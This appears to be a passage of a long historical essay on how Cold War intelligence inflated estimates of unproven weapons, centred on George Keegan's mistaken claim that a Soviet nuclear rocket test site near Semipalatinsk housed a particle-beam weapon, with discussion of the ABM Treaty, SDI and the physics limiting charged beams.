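# Inflated Cold War estimates of unproven weapons: Soviet particle beams, the Strategic Defense Initiative and the fear of a rival's AGI

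## Why unproven weapons were hard to judge in the Cold War

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to judge weapons that the other was researching but had not shown to work. In 1977, for example, Major General George Keegan, who had just retired as head of US Air Force intelligence, publicly claimed that the Soviet Union was close to having a particle-beam weapon, which would destroy missile warheads with particles fired at nearly the speed of light. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme on defence against ballistic missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly known as Star Wars. It alarmed Soviet leaders, although their own scientists doubted it would work. Neither the Soviet beam weapon nor the American space-based shield ever entered service.

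Artificial general intelligence (AGI) raises a related problem. AGI is, roughly, AI that performs a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. Some Americans and some Chinese fear that the other country will develop it first, and they too can see only part of the research they are judging.

### Why a shield can look like a threat

By the 1970s neither superpower could stop a large nuclear attack by the other. Each held back because the other could destroy it in return, which strategists call deterrence. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, and a second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. Striking first made no sense as long as enough of the enemy's missiles would survive to retaliate.

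The political scientist Robert Jervis saw considerable advantages in mutual deterrence. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) pointed out that both sides can have a secure second strike at the same time, and that this is fairly cheap, since the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. If a rival spends heavily on a first-strike capability, a country can cancel the effect by spending much less on protecting its own missiles. Jervis counted weapons that defend cities as offensive under deterrence, because a country that could shield its cities would no longer have to fear retaliation and could threaten others more freely.

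A missile defence that stops only some warheads is most useful to a country that strikes first, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a country has 2,000 warheads and its rival can intercept 150. If the country fires all of them, 1,850 get through. If the rival strikes first and destroys all but 200, only 50 get through when the country retaliates. The defence stops 150 warheads in both cases, but that is 7.5 percent of the full attack and 75 percent of the weakened one.

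American intelligence agencies applied this reasoning to the Soviet Union in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgement in which agencies can record their dissent. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1982), they judged that Soviet planners would probably lack confidence in their defences against a full-scale American attack, but would see considerable value in them if a Soviet first strike had already weakened the American retaliation. Reagan gave his speech five months later, and Soviet leaders drew the matching conclusion about the United States, as Podvig recounts from Soviet documents in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*

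The argument has limits, because a leader would have to be reckless to attack. Fifty warheads would still be a catastrophe, and an attacker could not count on destroying missile submarines at sea. Jervis wrote that finding them was the hardest problem for a state that wanted to free its cities from the threat of retaliation. But planners on the other side have to consider what a leaky defence might grow into, so they have reason to worry even without a working shield.

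### What the ABM Treaty limited

The two governments had tried to settle the matter with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. They reasoned that a rival would naturally respond to a shield by building more missiles, so limiting shields would remove one reason to build missiles. Each side promised not to defend its whole territory or lay the base for such a defence. Each could keep two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, one around the capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Defending silos was less provocative than defending cities because it protected a country's ability to retaliate but left its population exposed. Early-warning radars built after 1972 had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could not easily guide a defence of the interior.

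A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but shut the site down within months of activating it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the site cost too much for the little protection it gave.

The negotiators of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also considered weapons that nobody had yet built. Article V forbade both countries from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Lasers and particle beams counted as systems based on "other physical principles". In its letter submitting the treaty to President Richard Nixon, the Department of State (1972) explained that neither side could deploy such a system in place of interceptors, launchers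 or radars, and that the two would discuss specific limits if one appeared. The treaty did allow testing at fixed sites on land, so an experimental laser at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, which the State Department listed as the Soviet test range, would not have broken it.

The treaty did not restrict research because neither country could verify limits on it. Each checked the other's compliance with what the treaty calls national technical means, mostly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. But neither could see inside the other's laboratories. Both therefore understood the ban on development and testing to begin when equipment moved from the laboratory to field tests, as the Arms Control Association notes. This rule was sensible for enforcement, but it left the least visible stage of a weapon's development unrestricted.

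### Counting missiles and judging laboratories

Estimates of ordinary weapons were also wrong, sometimes by a wide margin. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by Garthoff, who had worked on the CIA's estimates, gives figures for two cases. During the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, American intelligence projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 refuelling tankers. In the "missile gap" that followed, an estimate of December 1957 allowed for up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, when the true number was four. Photographs from U-2 aircraft did much to correct the first error, and satellite photographs did much to correct the second.

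The agencies sometimes guessed too low. In 1960 they put the Soviet requirement for medium- and intermediate-range missiles at 250 launchers, and the force eventually reached 709. Garthoff blames their habit of assuming that Soviet planners shared American priorities and so cared most about intercontinental weapons. Here too, the agencies used photographs of new launch sites to correct the estimate within a few years.

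A laboratory programme gives a photo interpreter much less to work with. Satellites can record a building, its size and the railway cars outside it, but not what the people inside hope to make. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) describes how American satellites followed in some detail the construction of the site behind Keegan's claims, and how Keegan still mistook its purpose. In such a case, it remains unclear whether the programme exists, whether the weapon can work and when it could be ready.

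Once a missile has flown and sits in a silo, it is clear that a rival has pursued the weapon, that it works and that it is ready for use. For a research programme, these are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. A country may spend heavily on a device that physics rules out, ignore one that would work, or have a real programme on a feasible weapon that is thirty years from use. In the 1982 estimate on Soviet missile defence, analysts kept the questions separate. They had only "limited indications" that Soviet scientists had studied the feasibility of particle beam weapons. They doubted that the Soviet Union could yet build one, and they put any ground-based prototype, if one was possible, at least 10 to 15 years away. They had much stronger evidence of a laser weapon programme, but could not say how a ground-based laser would operate despite the cloud that covers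 much of the Soviet Union.

Whether a weapon can work is an unusual question for an intelligence service, because the rival may not know the answer either. Moscow had a record of the number of Soviet ICBMs in 1961, and a well-placed spy could in principle have copied it. But no file held the answer to whether a particle beam could destroy a warhead at long range, so a spy could have stolen only the opinions of Soviet physicists, who might have been wrong. A huge building shows only that somebody was willing to pay for it, though analysts can easily mistake it for proof that the weapon inside works.

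It is also hard to judge when a weapon will be ready, and even a pause in testing can be interpreted in opposite ways. The Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile was finished and already being deployed. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought, correctly, that the engineers had run into trouble. The agencies did not agree until 1961, by which time satellites could be used to search for the missiles directly.

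### Worst cases, inflated threats and the security dilemma

Faced with gaps like these, analysts often made worst-case estimates, resolving each uncertainty in the way most dangerous to their own side. Garthoff reports their reasoning that an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only provide too much insurance. This is a defensible hedge against a single uncertainty, but it can mislead when an estimate combines several. If the existence of a weapons programme, the feasibility of the weapon and its early completion each have an even chance, and the three are independent, the chance that all are true is one in eight. A worst-case estimate that describes only this outcome can easily leave out the seven other combinations, which are each just as likely.

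Garthoff's deeper objection is that the extra insurance could do harm. American estimators mostly treated Soviet plans as fixed and seldom allowed that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones. If they were, a high estimate that shaped American forces could help bring about the threat it described.

This is a case of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis stresses that neither side needs to have aggressive intent. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that large threatened every country with a coast or colonies. Jervis argues that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Missile defence is hard to classify in this way because a leaky shield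 that couldn't stop a full first strike might still stop a weakened retaliation, which would help the side that attacked first.

Research can set off the same dilemma before anyone has built a weapon. In Jervis's example, a state that relies on missile submarines may study how to hunt submarines to learn what a rival could do to its own. To the rival, that research looks much like preparation for an attack on its submarines. The same would hold for beam weapons, since the obvious way to find out whether a rival's beam could work is to try to build one.

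How frightened a government should be also depends on how much harm it thinks a rival's lead would do. Jervis recalls the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Better intelligence on Soviet progress would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the consequences of a Soviet lead.

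Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or nearer than the available evidence supports. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, uses the term more narrowly, for exaggeration by someone who knows better and wants to persuade. She distinguishes it from "threat emphasis", where the speaker sincerely believes the danger is huge, and from plain misperception. The distinction matters morally, but, as she concedes, it is hard to apply without knowing what the speaker intended. The wider definition requires only comparing the statement with the evidence, which historians can often do. Under that definition, a worst-case estimate becomes threat inflation only when somebody passes it on as the likely case.

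Politicians and government agencies mostly have incentives to overstate threats. Rosenberg argues that politicians are usually hurt more by seeming to understate a threat than by overstating it. Agencies set up to deal with a danger also depend on it for their budgets. There are exceptions, such as Mitt Romney, who was hurt in the 2012 presidential campaign by calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat.

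### Chronology, 1972–1992

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) compiled most of these dates. The dates for beam weapons come from Pike, and the July 1985 date for the Soviet decision comes from Podvig.

- **May 1972:** Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sign the ABM Treaty in Moscow. It enters into force in October.
- **July 1974:** A protocol reduces the permitted defence sites from two to one for each country.
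- **May 1977:** The trade journal *Aviation Week & Space Technology* publishes the case for a Soviet beam weapon. President Jimmy Carter and his defence secretary, Harold Brown, reject it.
- **1978–1980:** The United States begins work on a chemical laser, a targeting system and large optics for a possible laser weapon in space.
- **March 1983:** Reagan announces the research programme that becomes SDI.
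- **Summer 1983:** American officials disclose that the Soviet Union is building a big early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, some 800 kilometres inside the country and so in breach of the ABM Treaty.
- **March 1985:** Talks on nuclear and space weapons open in Geneva. Soviet negotiators seek a ban on "space-strike arms" that would cover even research.
- **July 1985:** The Soviet leadership approves long-term research towards a layered missile defence of its own.
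- **October 1985:** The Reagan administration adopts a "broad" reading of the ABM Treaty, under which it could develop and test lasers and particle beams in space but not deploy them. Reagan keeps SDI within the older, narrower reading as a matter of policy.
- **October 1986:** At Reykjavik, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev come close to agreeing on deep cuts in missiles, and fail over SDI tests outside the laboratory.
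- **December 1987:** The two sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in Washington, after the Soviet Union has stopped making limits on SDI a condition.
- **September–October 1989:** The Soviet Union agrees to eliminate the Krasnoyarsk radar, and its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admits that it violates the treaty.
- **January 1991:** President George H. W. Bush narrows SDI's aim from stopping a large attack to stopping a limited one.
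- **September 1992:** Visitors tour the site near Semipalatinsk that Keegan had linked to beam weapons, and learn that Soviet engineers had tested nuclear rocket reactors there.

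## The Semipalatinsk site: how a nuclear rocket test centre was taken for a beam weapon

The site behind Keegan's claims lay in the Soviet nuclear test range near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Keegan began following it in 1973. American agencies had good photographs of it but did not agree on its purpose. Pike records that the CIA called it URDF-3, for Unidentified Research and Development Facility 3, while Air Force intelligence called it PNUT, for Possible Nuclear Underground Test. Soviet engineers called it Baikal-1 and tested reactors for nuclear rockets there. In such a rocket, a reactor supplies the heat that burning fuel supplies in an ordinary rocket. Liquid hydrogen flows through the hot reactor, turns to gas and rushes out of a nozzle.

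In July 1974 a US government agency was so puzzled by the site that it sponsored an experiment in which a supposed psychic, Pat Price, tried to describe it from its map coordinates. *An Analysis of a Remote-Viewing Experiment of URDF-3* (1975) compared Price's statements with what was known of the layout. The blogger Ersby (2017) identifies the analyst who wrote it as D. Stillman of Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The analyst judged the experiment a failure. Price had drawn a strikingly accurate crane, but also a swimming pool and a 500-foot antenna that did not exist. The analyst admitted he was biased, because he had wanted the method to work so that it might establish the site's "true purpose". At the end of 1975 he still did not know what the site was for, although he knew its layout down to the four security fences.

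### How Keegan built his case

Clarence Robinson, the military editor of *Aviation Week*, published the fullest account of the argument inside the government. The CIA kept a copy of his report as *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons* (Robinson, 1977). He relied heavily on unnamed officials, and the New York Times article *Soviet Breakthrough Is Reported in Work on an Anti-Missile Beam* (1977) noted that his account largely reflected Keegan's views. His report is a good guide to what Keegan's side believed, but is less reliable on what his critics said.

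Long before any instrument had picked up emissions from the site, a civilian scientist at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio told Keegan that it seemed to be meant to generate nuclear power for a beam weapon. Keegan then recruited young physicists to work out how the machine might operate. They proposed that nuclear explosions inside underground steel spheres supplied the energy, which cables carried to giant capacitors in the main building. An electron injector and an accelerator would then use the stored energy to make a beam of protons, and magnets would steer the beam into airless underground tubes, about a kilometre long, that imitated conditions in space.

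A panel of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board spent three days reviewing this theory at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California and rejected nearly all of it. Some members had worked on Seesaw, an American particle-beam weapon project that the Pentagon had abandoned. They saw no way to control or stabilise such a beam.

Within a few months, an official told Robinson, Keegan's physicists had overcome every objection. Critics had doubted that anyone could weld steel thick enough to contain a nuclear explosion, but the team found a Soviet welding process that, some officials said, made joints as strong as the steel. Others had said that the pulses of power would burn up any known cable, but the team found pressurised gas lines that could carry them. For energy storage, the team pointed to Soviet capacitors filled with pressurised water.

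These answers concerned whether Soviet engineers could make the parts of a beam weapon. Even if all correct, they gave little reason to think that the parts were in the building at Semipalatinsk. Much of the technology also had peaceful uses. An American physicist told Robinson that scientists from the two countries had exchanged visits freely for 15 years, mostly about commercial power generation.

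In 1975 Keegan took his findings to William Colby, the director of the CIA, who convened the agency's Nuclear Intelligence Panel. Keegan's team presented its evidence at a final three-day meeting in 1976. According to one of Robinson's officials, the panel found no technical errors in the Air Force's work and agreed that the Soviet Union was making a massive effort in the relevant technologies, but could not accept Keegan's detailed conclusions about the site. Air Force intelligence never received a copy of the panel's report, so the official's account may be hearsay. If it is right, the panel judged the scale of the Soviet effort separately from the purpose of the site, which Keegan's team had treated as a single question.

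### What the satellites recorded

The main building was 200 feet wide and 700 feet long (about 61 by 213 metres), with reinforced concrete walls 10 feet thick. Keegan's side believed that it held the accelerator, the electron injectors and the power supply. Pike, who drew on a trip report by Elliot Kennel, one of the visitors of 1992, explains that it was the reactor test building, and that it was so large because it had to service three test reactors at once. Thick concrete walls suit a reactor at least as well as an accelerator. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's history of the complex, *Baykal-1 (Baikal) Research Reactor Complex*, supports Pike on the number of reactors: two operated there, and Soviet engineers began a third but never finished it.

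American satellites also photographed workers digging four holes in solid granite and putting up frames over them. Other workers in a nearby building made curved steel segments, enough for two spheres about 18 metres across. The spheres were storage tanks for liquid hydrogen, but Keegan's side thought they would capture the energy of nuclear explosions, and some other American physicists thought they were for storing nuclear fuel or waste.

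Robinson reported that the steel segments were extremely thick, which is why the two sides had argued over welding. According to Pike, the builders filled the gap between each tank and the rock with concrete, so the rock supported the tank and the steel could be relatively thin. A buried hydrogen tank did not need the very strong walls that a vessel for nuclear explosions would have needed. Keegan's team had tried to show that Soviet welders could join very thick steel, but it would have learned more by checking how thick the steel was.

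American analysts correctly identified the liquid hydrogen in railway tank cars near the site but disagreed about its use. Keegan's side thought that Soviet engineers needed it to chill the beam tubes, because stray gas condenses on very cold surfaces and leaves a better vacuum. Some officials added that it might cushion the explosions in the spheres. American scientists objected that liquid hydrogen was too dangerous for such work, and Keegan's team replied with Soviet papers describing that use. The hydrogen was in fact rocket propellant, and the cars were filling the underground tanks with it.

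Five concentric rings of upright sensors also once surrounded the building. The rings were about five kilometres apart, with a sensor every five degrees, for a total of 360 if all the rings were complete. American analysts first thought the sensors tracked clouds of hydrogen gas, but the layout was so precise that some came to believe they measured where a beam struck. The sensors actually monitored radiation released by open-air reactor tests, so the first guess was nearly right. Placing sensors in every direction makes more sense for tracking something that drifts with the wind than for measuring a beam that, under the same theory, ran through an underground tube.

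The last observation strengthened Keegan's case the most. His team had predicted that Soviet experimenters would have to vent hydrogen gas, and that American early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of missile launches, could pick it up. American instruments detected activity at the site seven times from November 1975. Officials reported large hydrogen flames and traces of tritium in the upper atmosphere. Nuclear explosions, which Keegan's theory required, can produce tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, but so can reactors. The flames were burning hydrogen propellant from the rocket reactors being tested.

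Keegan's supporters could fairly say that his prediction had come true. But an observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Anyone who knew that trains were delivering liquid hydrogen to a nuclear site could have expected hydrogen to come out again, whatever the engineers were doing with it. The flames were good evidence against an explanation that did not involve hydrogen, but they could not be used to distinguish a beam weapon from a nuclear rocket, which nobody seems to have considered.

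### Why nobody seems to have suggested a rocket

Robinson counted about 20 rival explanations from physicists and the CIA's nuclear advisers. He described two as theories of the whole site. One was that it tested supersonic ramjets, jet engines that use their own forward speed to compress the air. The other was that it tested nuclear reactors for commercial use, since its layout resembled that of some Soviet reactors. The second theory was partly right, because Soviet engineers were testing reactors, but for rockets. An official told Robinson that the Air Force had disproved every rival theory, "at least to USAF satisfaction".

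Pike found no indication that anyone had proposed a nuclear rocket as an explanation for the site. Robinson's article is consistent with this, but it leaves most of the 20 theories undescribed, so someone may have suggested a rocket and failed to persuade the others.

The omission is odd, because the United States had spent years building nuclear rocket reactors. Koenig's *Experience Gained from the Space Nuclear Rocket Program (Rover)* describes how Los Alamos designed and tested them after the programme began in 1955. The largest, Phoebus, reached a peak power of 4,080 megawatts. The analyst of 1975, who also could not explain the Soviet site, worked at Los Alamos if Ersby has identified him correctly.

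Pike suggests some reasons for the mistake. The United States had ended its nuclear rocket programme before the Soviet reactor tests began, the Soviet Union had not announced one, and nobody could see what mission such a rocket would serve. An analyst who assumed that Soviet planners thought like American ones would have had little reason to look for a project that the United States had just dropped.

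Keegan's supporters accused his critics of much the same habit. They said the veterans of Seesaw assumed the Soviet Union could not build a beam weapon because the United States had tried and failed. Neither side seems to have asked whether Soviet engineers were still working on nuclear rockets, which the Americans had also given up.

*Gas Core Nuclear Thermal Rocket Engine Research and Development* (Gurfink, 1992) describes extensive Soviet research on nuclear rockets between 1957 and the mid-1970s. The National Nuclear Center of Kazakhstan's *IGR Reactor* dates the order for an experimental graphite reactor at the Semipalatinsk range to May 1958. From 1962 scientists used it to study fuels and materials for nuclear propulsion and other reactors. Baikal-1 was a late stage of the rocket research.

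Soviet secrecy made the site harder to recognise. According to Pike, engineers scheduled reactor tests for times when American photographic satellites would not be overhead. Early-warning satellites could still record a burst of heat, but analysts could not tell what kind of machine had produced it. So the Americans had clear pictures of the tanks and buildings and good evidence of large flames, but no picture of the site during a test.

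### The public argument of 1977

Keegan retired in January 1977 and took his case to the public. On 2 May *Aviation Week* published Robinson's report with an editorial by Robert Hotz, who wrote that the magazine had been following the story for more than a year. Robinson included some of the doubts, acknowledging a "great difference of opinion" among officials over whether the Soviet Union was building or testing a beam weapon at all. He attributed the most alarming dates, a prototype as early as 1978 and an operational weapon by 1980, to "some officials". Pike attributes the 1980 date to Keegan.

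Robinson had written of seven tests that "may be related" to a beam device, but in his editorial Hotz claimed "hard proof of eight successful Soviet tests" of beam-weapon technology. He also claimed that the Soviet Union had a workable experimental model, and that American officials had kept the news from their country's leaders through "a conspiracy of skepticism and silence". Hotz may have believed every word, but the editorial was threat inflation in the wider sense, because it presented the danger as nearer and better proved than his own reporter's evidence allowed.

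The Pentagon responded the same day and called the possibility of an imminent weapon "remote". One Pentagon official told the New York Times that the article was highly speculative, though he conceded that it might be true and that there was "no question they're working on something".

Carter said he saw no likelihood of a Soviet breakthrough in a new weapon that would endanger the United States. Brown, his defence secretary, called the claim "without foundation" and said that the technically qualified people he knew agreed. He thought the evidence did not show that the Soviet Union was even very far along. The CIA said, more narrowly, that it did not believe the Soviet Union had made a breakthrough that could lead to a particle-beam weapon capable of neutralising missiles.

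Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, the acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), told members of Congress that no available evidence showed the Soviets had succeeded in developing such a weapon. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a former director of the DIA, objected to Keegan's reasoning. One worst-case analysis may be right, he said, "but something that depends on a whole group of them never is". "Never" was too strong, but he had identified the weakness in Keegan's theory, which required exploding spheres, novel cables, huge capacitors and a stable beam all at once.

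These officials were right about the weapon, but none of them offered the public another explanation for the building, the spheres and the flames. Keegan had an explanation for each, while officials could say only that they were not persuaded. The government's position was more accurate, but it was a weak reply to his detailed account.

Keegan's supporters also had arguments that did not depend on Semipalatinsk. A short article published beside Robinson's report recalled that Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee in 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket would be impossible for many years. Within about a decade the Soviet Union was testing one. The story is a fair warning against trusting eminent doubters too much, but it does not help anyone choose between proposed weapons, because advocates of any device that experts reject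 can cite it.

The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Laser and Charged Particle Beam Weapons* (1977) made a more careful case. It acknowledged that only a minority in American intelligence thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. But American scientists had too little experience with beam weapons to say with confidence whether the Soviet Union was ahead or behind. The Soviet effort seemed to have far more resources than the American one, though the paper conceded that resources were not always a reliable guide to results. It concluded that the United States should do more research to avoid being caught unaware. This argument holds even though Keegan was wrong about the site, because it rests on American ignorance of what beam weapons could do.

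The following year, Tony Geraghty's *Sunday Times* article *New death beam threatens arms balance* quoted Willard Bennett, a scientist who had belonged to the American team that gave up beam-weapon work in 1972. Bennett said he had come to "exactly the same conclusion" as Keegan, though without access to much of the intelligence. His agreement showed that someone outside the Air Force shared Keegan's suspicion of a Soviet beam programme, but he was in no better position to identify the site. The Pentagon told Geraghty that much of *Aviation Week*'s technical data was accurate but that the magazine had exaggerated Soviet progress.

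Officials had rejected Keegan's conclusion, but according to Pike the controversy still put political pressure on the Carter administration to expand American work on directed-energy weapons.

### What visitors found in September 1992

The mystery lasted until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Early in 1992, as Russian scientists prepared to describe their plans for a nuclear rocket, people began to suggest that the Americans had mistaken rocket test stands for a beam weapon. That September, American specialists attended a conference on nuclear rocket engines at Semipalatinsk-21, the closed town that served the test range, and toured the site.

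The US Department of Energy had sent the visitors to find out whether Soviet fuels and test facilities could make an American nuclear rocket programme cheaper and faster, not to look for beam weapons. Hill, Stanley and Martinell reported on the trip in an abstract that The Living Moon's *Russian Military Outposts* reproduces. The delegation had two half-day tours of Baikal-1 and two hours at the older graphite reactor elsewhere on the range. Because the group was large and the time short, it could not get answers to all its prepared questions.

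A guided tour of that length would be weak evidence if the hosts had wanted to hide something. The rocket explanation is convincing mainly because it accounts for all five observations with a technology that both countries were known to have worked on. It explains the tank cars, the buried spheres and the flames as the delivery, storage and use of one propellant. Keegan's team had to assume a separate feat of Soviet engineering for almost every stage of the beam weapon.

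Later evidence also points to reactor work at the site. The National Nuclear Center of Kazakhstan's *IVG.1M Reactor* confirms that the original version of a reactor still at Baikal-1 tested fuel assemblies and cores for nuclear propulsion, among other uses. From 1996 to 1998, according to NTI, Kazakhstan shipped 221 used fuel assemblies from the complex to Russia. American specialists also helped to install alarms and a system to track nuclear material there. The reactor and used fuel are physical evidence of far more reactor work than the visitors could have seen in two half-days.

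Keegan's theory had meanwhile found believers in the Soviet Union. Kennel heard that in the 1980s many young Russian scientists were thrilled to be sent to Semipalatinsk, because Western reports had led them to expect work on "Keegan's beam". Their morale suffered when they learned it did not exist.

### What the 1992 account leaves open

Pike calls the mistake one of the major intelligence failures of the Cold War, but he also listed what he could not explain. The main puzzle is that American intelligence had reportedly observed more than half a dozen tests around 1976, which did not seem to match the test dates that Soviet sources gave. Bellona (2018), a Norwegian environmental organisation, puts the first tests of the Soviet rocket engine in 1978. If that date is right, the engine could not have produced the flames seen around 1976.

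Reactor and fuel tests, which came before tests of a complete engine, may explain most of the gap. NTI dates the first chain reaction in Baikal-1's IVG-1 reactor to 7 March 1975, eight months before the first of the American detections. A second abstract on The Living Moon's page, by Smetannikov and colleagues, describes large-scale tests of rocket fuel assemblies in this reactor between 1975 and 1990. Ponomarev-Stepnoi, Talyzin and colleagues (1999), in *Work on domestically produced nuclear rocket motors*, explain that Soviet engineers tested the parts first, since the reactor core was modular and its components could be perfected separately. The timing fits a reactor test site, though only a dated log of hydrogen runs could match each American detection to a Soviet test.

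It is also unclear how the Americans detected the tritium. Pike assumed that early-warning satellites and reconnaissance aircraft had monitored the tests, but he could not see how they would have detected flares of hot hydrogen containing tritium. Infrared sensors respond to heat, which would not obviously distinguish one form of hydrogen from another. Air samples collected downwind would be a more plausible source of the evidence, but neither Robinson nor Pike identifies such a source.

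The accounts of the tanks don't fully agree either. Robinson reported four holes and enough steel for two spheres, while Pike, relying on the visit, counted three hydrogen tanks. The site's location also varies between sources. Robinson put it about 35 miles south of Semipalatinsk, and the 1975 analysis put it 60 miles west-southwest. Both use the name URDF-3 and mention four headframes, the structures that stand over mine shafts, so they are describing the same place.

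Keegan was partly right to connect the area with directed-energy weapons. He would have been correct if he had said only that some research at Semipalatinsk might have a bearing on them. Pike cites a suggestion that one of the reactors supplied a supersonic flow of hydrogen for a gas-dynamic laser, which draws its energy from hot gas expanding rapidly through a nozzle. He also reports that scientists used the older graphite reactor to test lasers powered directly by a reactor, an idea that American scientists explored too. Neither project was a particle beam, and the rocket tests explain the five observations at least as well as either project does.

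## Whether beams could destroy missiles: the physics and the engineering

Keegan was wrong about the Semipalatinsk site, but the Soviet Union could still have been building a beam weapon somewhere else. An outsider could judge that possibility without secret information, because a beam that physics rules out would fail in both the United States and the Soviet Union. Harold Brown made this point at the National Press Club in May 1977, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Vulnerability Assessment of Charged Particle Beam Weapons* (1979). He said that "the laws of physics are the same" in both countries, and that there was no evidence that either knew how to steer a charged beam through the atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field.

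A month later the Heritage Foundation described a much more capable weapon. It thought a few ground stations could destroy warheads hundreds of miles away because air would not significantly weaken a charged-particle beam, a claim that could be checked with textbook physics.

### Why charged beams do not travel far

A particle beam damages a target by depositing energy inside it. Physicists measure each particle's energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy a proton gains when it is accelerated through one volt. The energy of a whole beam is its electric charge multiplied by the voltage that accelerated it, so one coulomb of protons at 250 million volts carries 250 megajoules, about as much as 60 kilograms of TNT. *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues, 1987), a study for the American Physical Society (APS), estimated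 that a beam would have to deliver roughly this much energy to break a missile's structure.

Getting the energy to the target is harder. Protons all have the same charge, so they repel each other and the beam spreads. The beam is also an electric current, and its magnetic field squeezes it together, but in a vacuum this force is always weaker than the repulsion. At 1 GeV (a billion electronvolts), it cancels about three-quarters of the repulsion, and the remaining quarter still spreads the beam. An accelerator in orbit would also build up the opposite charge as it fired, which would disturb the beam further. For these reasons, Physics Today's *Directed energy weapons* (1983) ruled out charged beams for long shots in space.

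In air, the beam knocks electrons off molecules, and the resulting charges cancel the repulsion between the beam's particles, so its magnetic field can hold it together. But these collisions also use up the beam's energy. Near sea level, a 1 GeV proton loses roughly a quarter of its energy in the first kilometre and stops after about three, if it does not hit an atomic nucleus sooner. The air above a ground station contains nearly three times as much matter as such a proton can cross. Designers hoped to fire rapid pulses, each heating and thinning the air for the next. Even so, Physics Today reported considerable doubt that such weapons would ever reach beyond a few kilometres, partly because the beams were unstable.

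The Earth's magnetic field also bends the path of any charged particle. The radius of the curve is

r = p / (qB),

where p is the particle's momentum, q its charge and B the strength of the field. A 1 GeV proton has a momentum of about 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ kilogram-metres per second and a charge of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. In a field of 5 × 10⁻⁵ tesla, typical of the Earth's surface, the radius comes to about 110 kilometres. If the operator fires at right angles to the field, the proton misses a straight line by about 4.5 metres after one kilometre and by about 450 metres after ten. It can never reach a target more than 220 kilometres away, because by then it has gone halfway round a circle.

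An operator could correct for a known bend by aiming to one side. But an error of one percent in the field strength or the protons' momentum would still move the beam by about 4.5 metres at a range of ten kilometres, enough to miss a warhead. The Heritage Foundation said that irregularities in the field might spoil the aim, but that there was too little evidence for firm conclusions. That was reasonable for the irregularities, but the average bend is far larger and was simple to calculate.

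### Seesaw and the MIT assessment

American scientists had already spent years on a ground-based beam. The Living Moon's *Space Warfare* dates the start of this project, Seesaw, to 1958, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency began to study particle beams for missile defence. The U.S. Air Force study describes a project whose name censors removed, but it must be Seesaw, because the same agency ran it for the same purpose until 1972. To get through the atmosphere, its beams needed particle energies in the GeV range and currents of thousands of amperes. A beam of 1,000 amperes at 1 GeV delivers a terawatt, or a million megawatts, during each pulse.

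Research on charged beams continued after the Pentagon dropped Seesaw. Ten years later, in 1982, the Livermore laboratory completed an accelerator designed to produce 10,000 amperes of electrons at 50 million electronvolts (0.05 GeV). Its main purpose was to test how such a beam travels through air, including whether it would hold together.

Four physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Bekefi, Feld, Parmentola and Tsipis, assessed particle-beam weapons in a January 1978 report (cited in the Space Studies Institute's *Military Implications of an SPS*). They published a version in *Nature* in 1980 as *Particle beam weapons*. *Physics Today* relied on that version for several of its objections to charged beams in space. It also used the MIT group's estimate of how many orbiting stations a defence would need. A handful would be enough at an altitude of 40,000 kilometres,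 but they would have to hit targets at enormous range. In low orbit the range might fall to about 1,000 kilometres, but the defence would need between 150 and 200 stations.

Parmentola and Tsipis (1979), in *Particle-Beam Weapons*, presented the argument to readers of *Scientific American*. The magazine's summary called it "questionable" whether anyone could build such a weapon, and added that it would be ineffective anyway because an enemy could counter it. The Air Force study described an MIT article, probably this one, as about the "impossibility" of charged-particle weapons, a stronger word than the magazine's. According to the study, it was reasonable to expect such weapons within 8 to 15 years. The study's purpose was to find ways of protecting American aircraft and missiles from Soviet beams, which was some reason to plan for their arrival.

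### Why designers turned to neutral atoms

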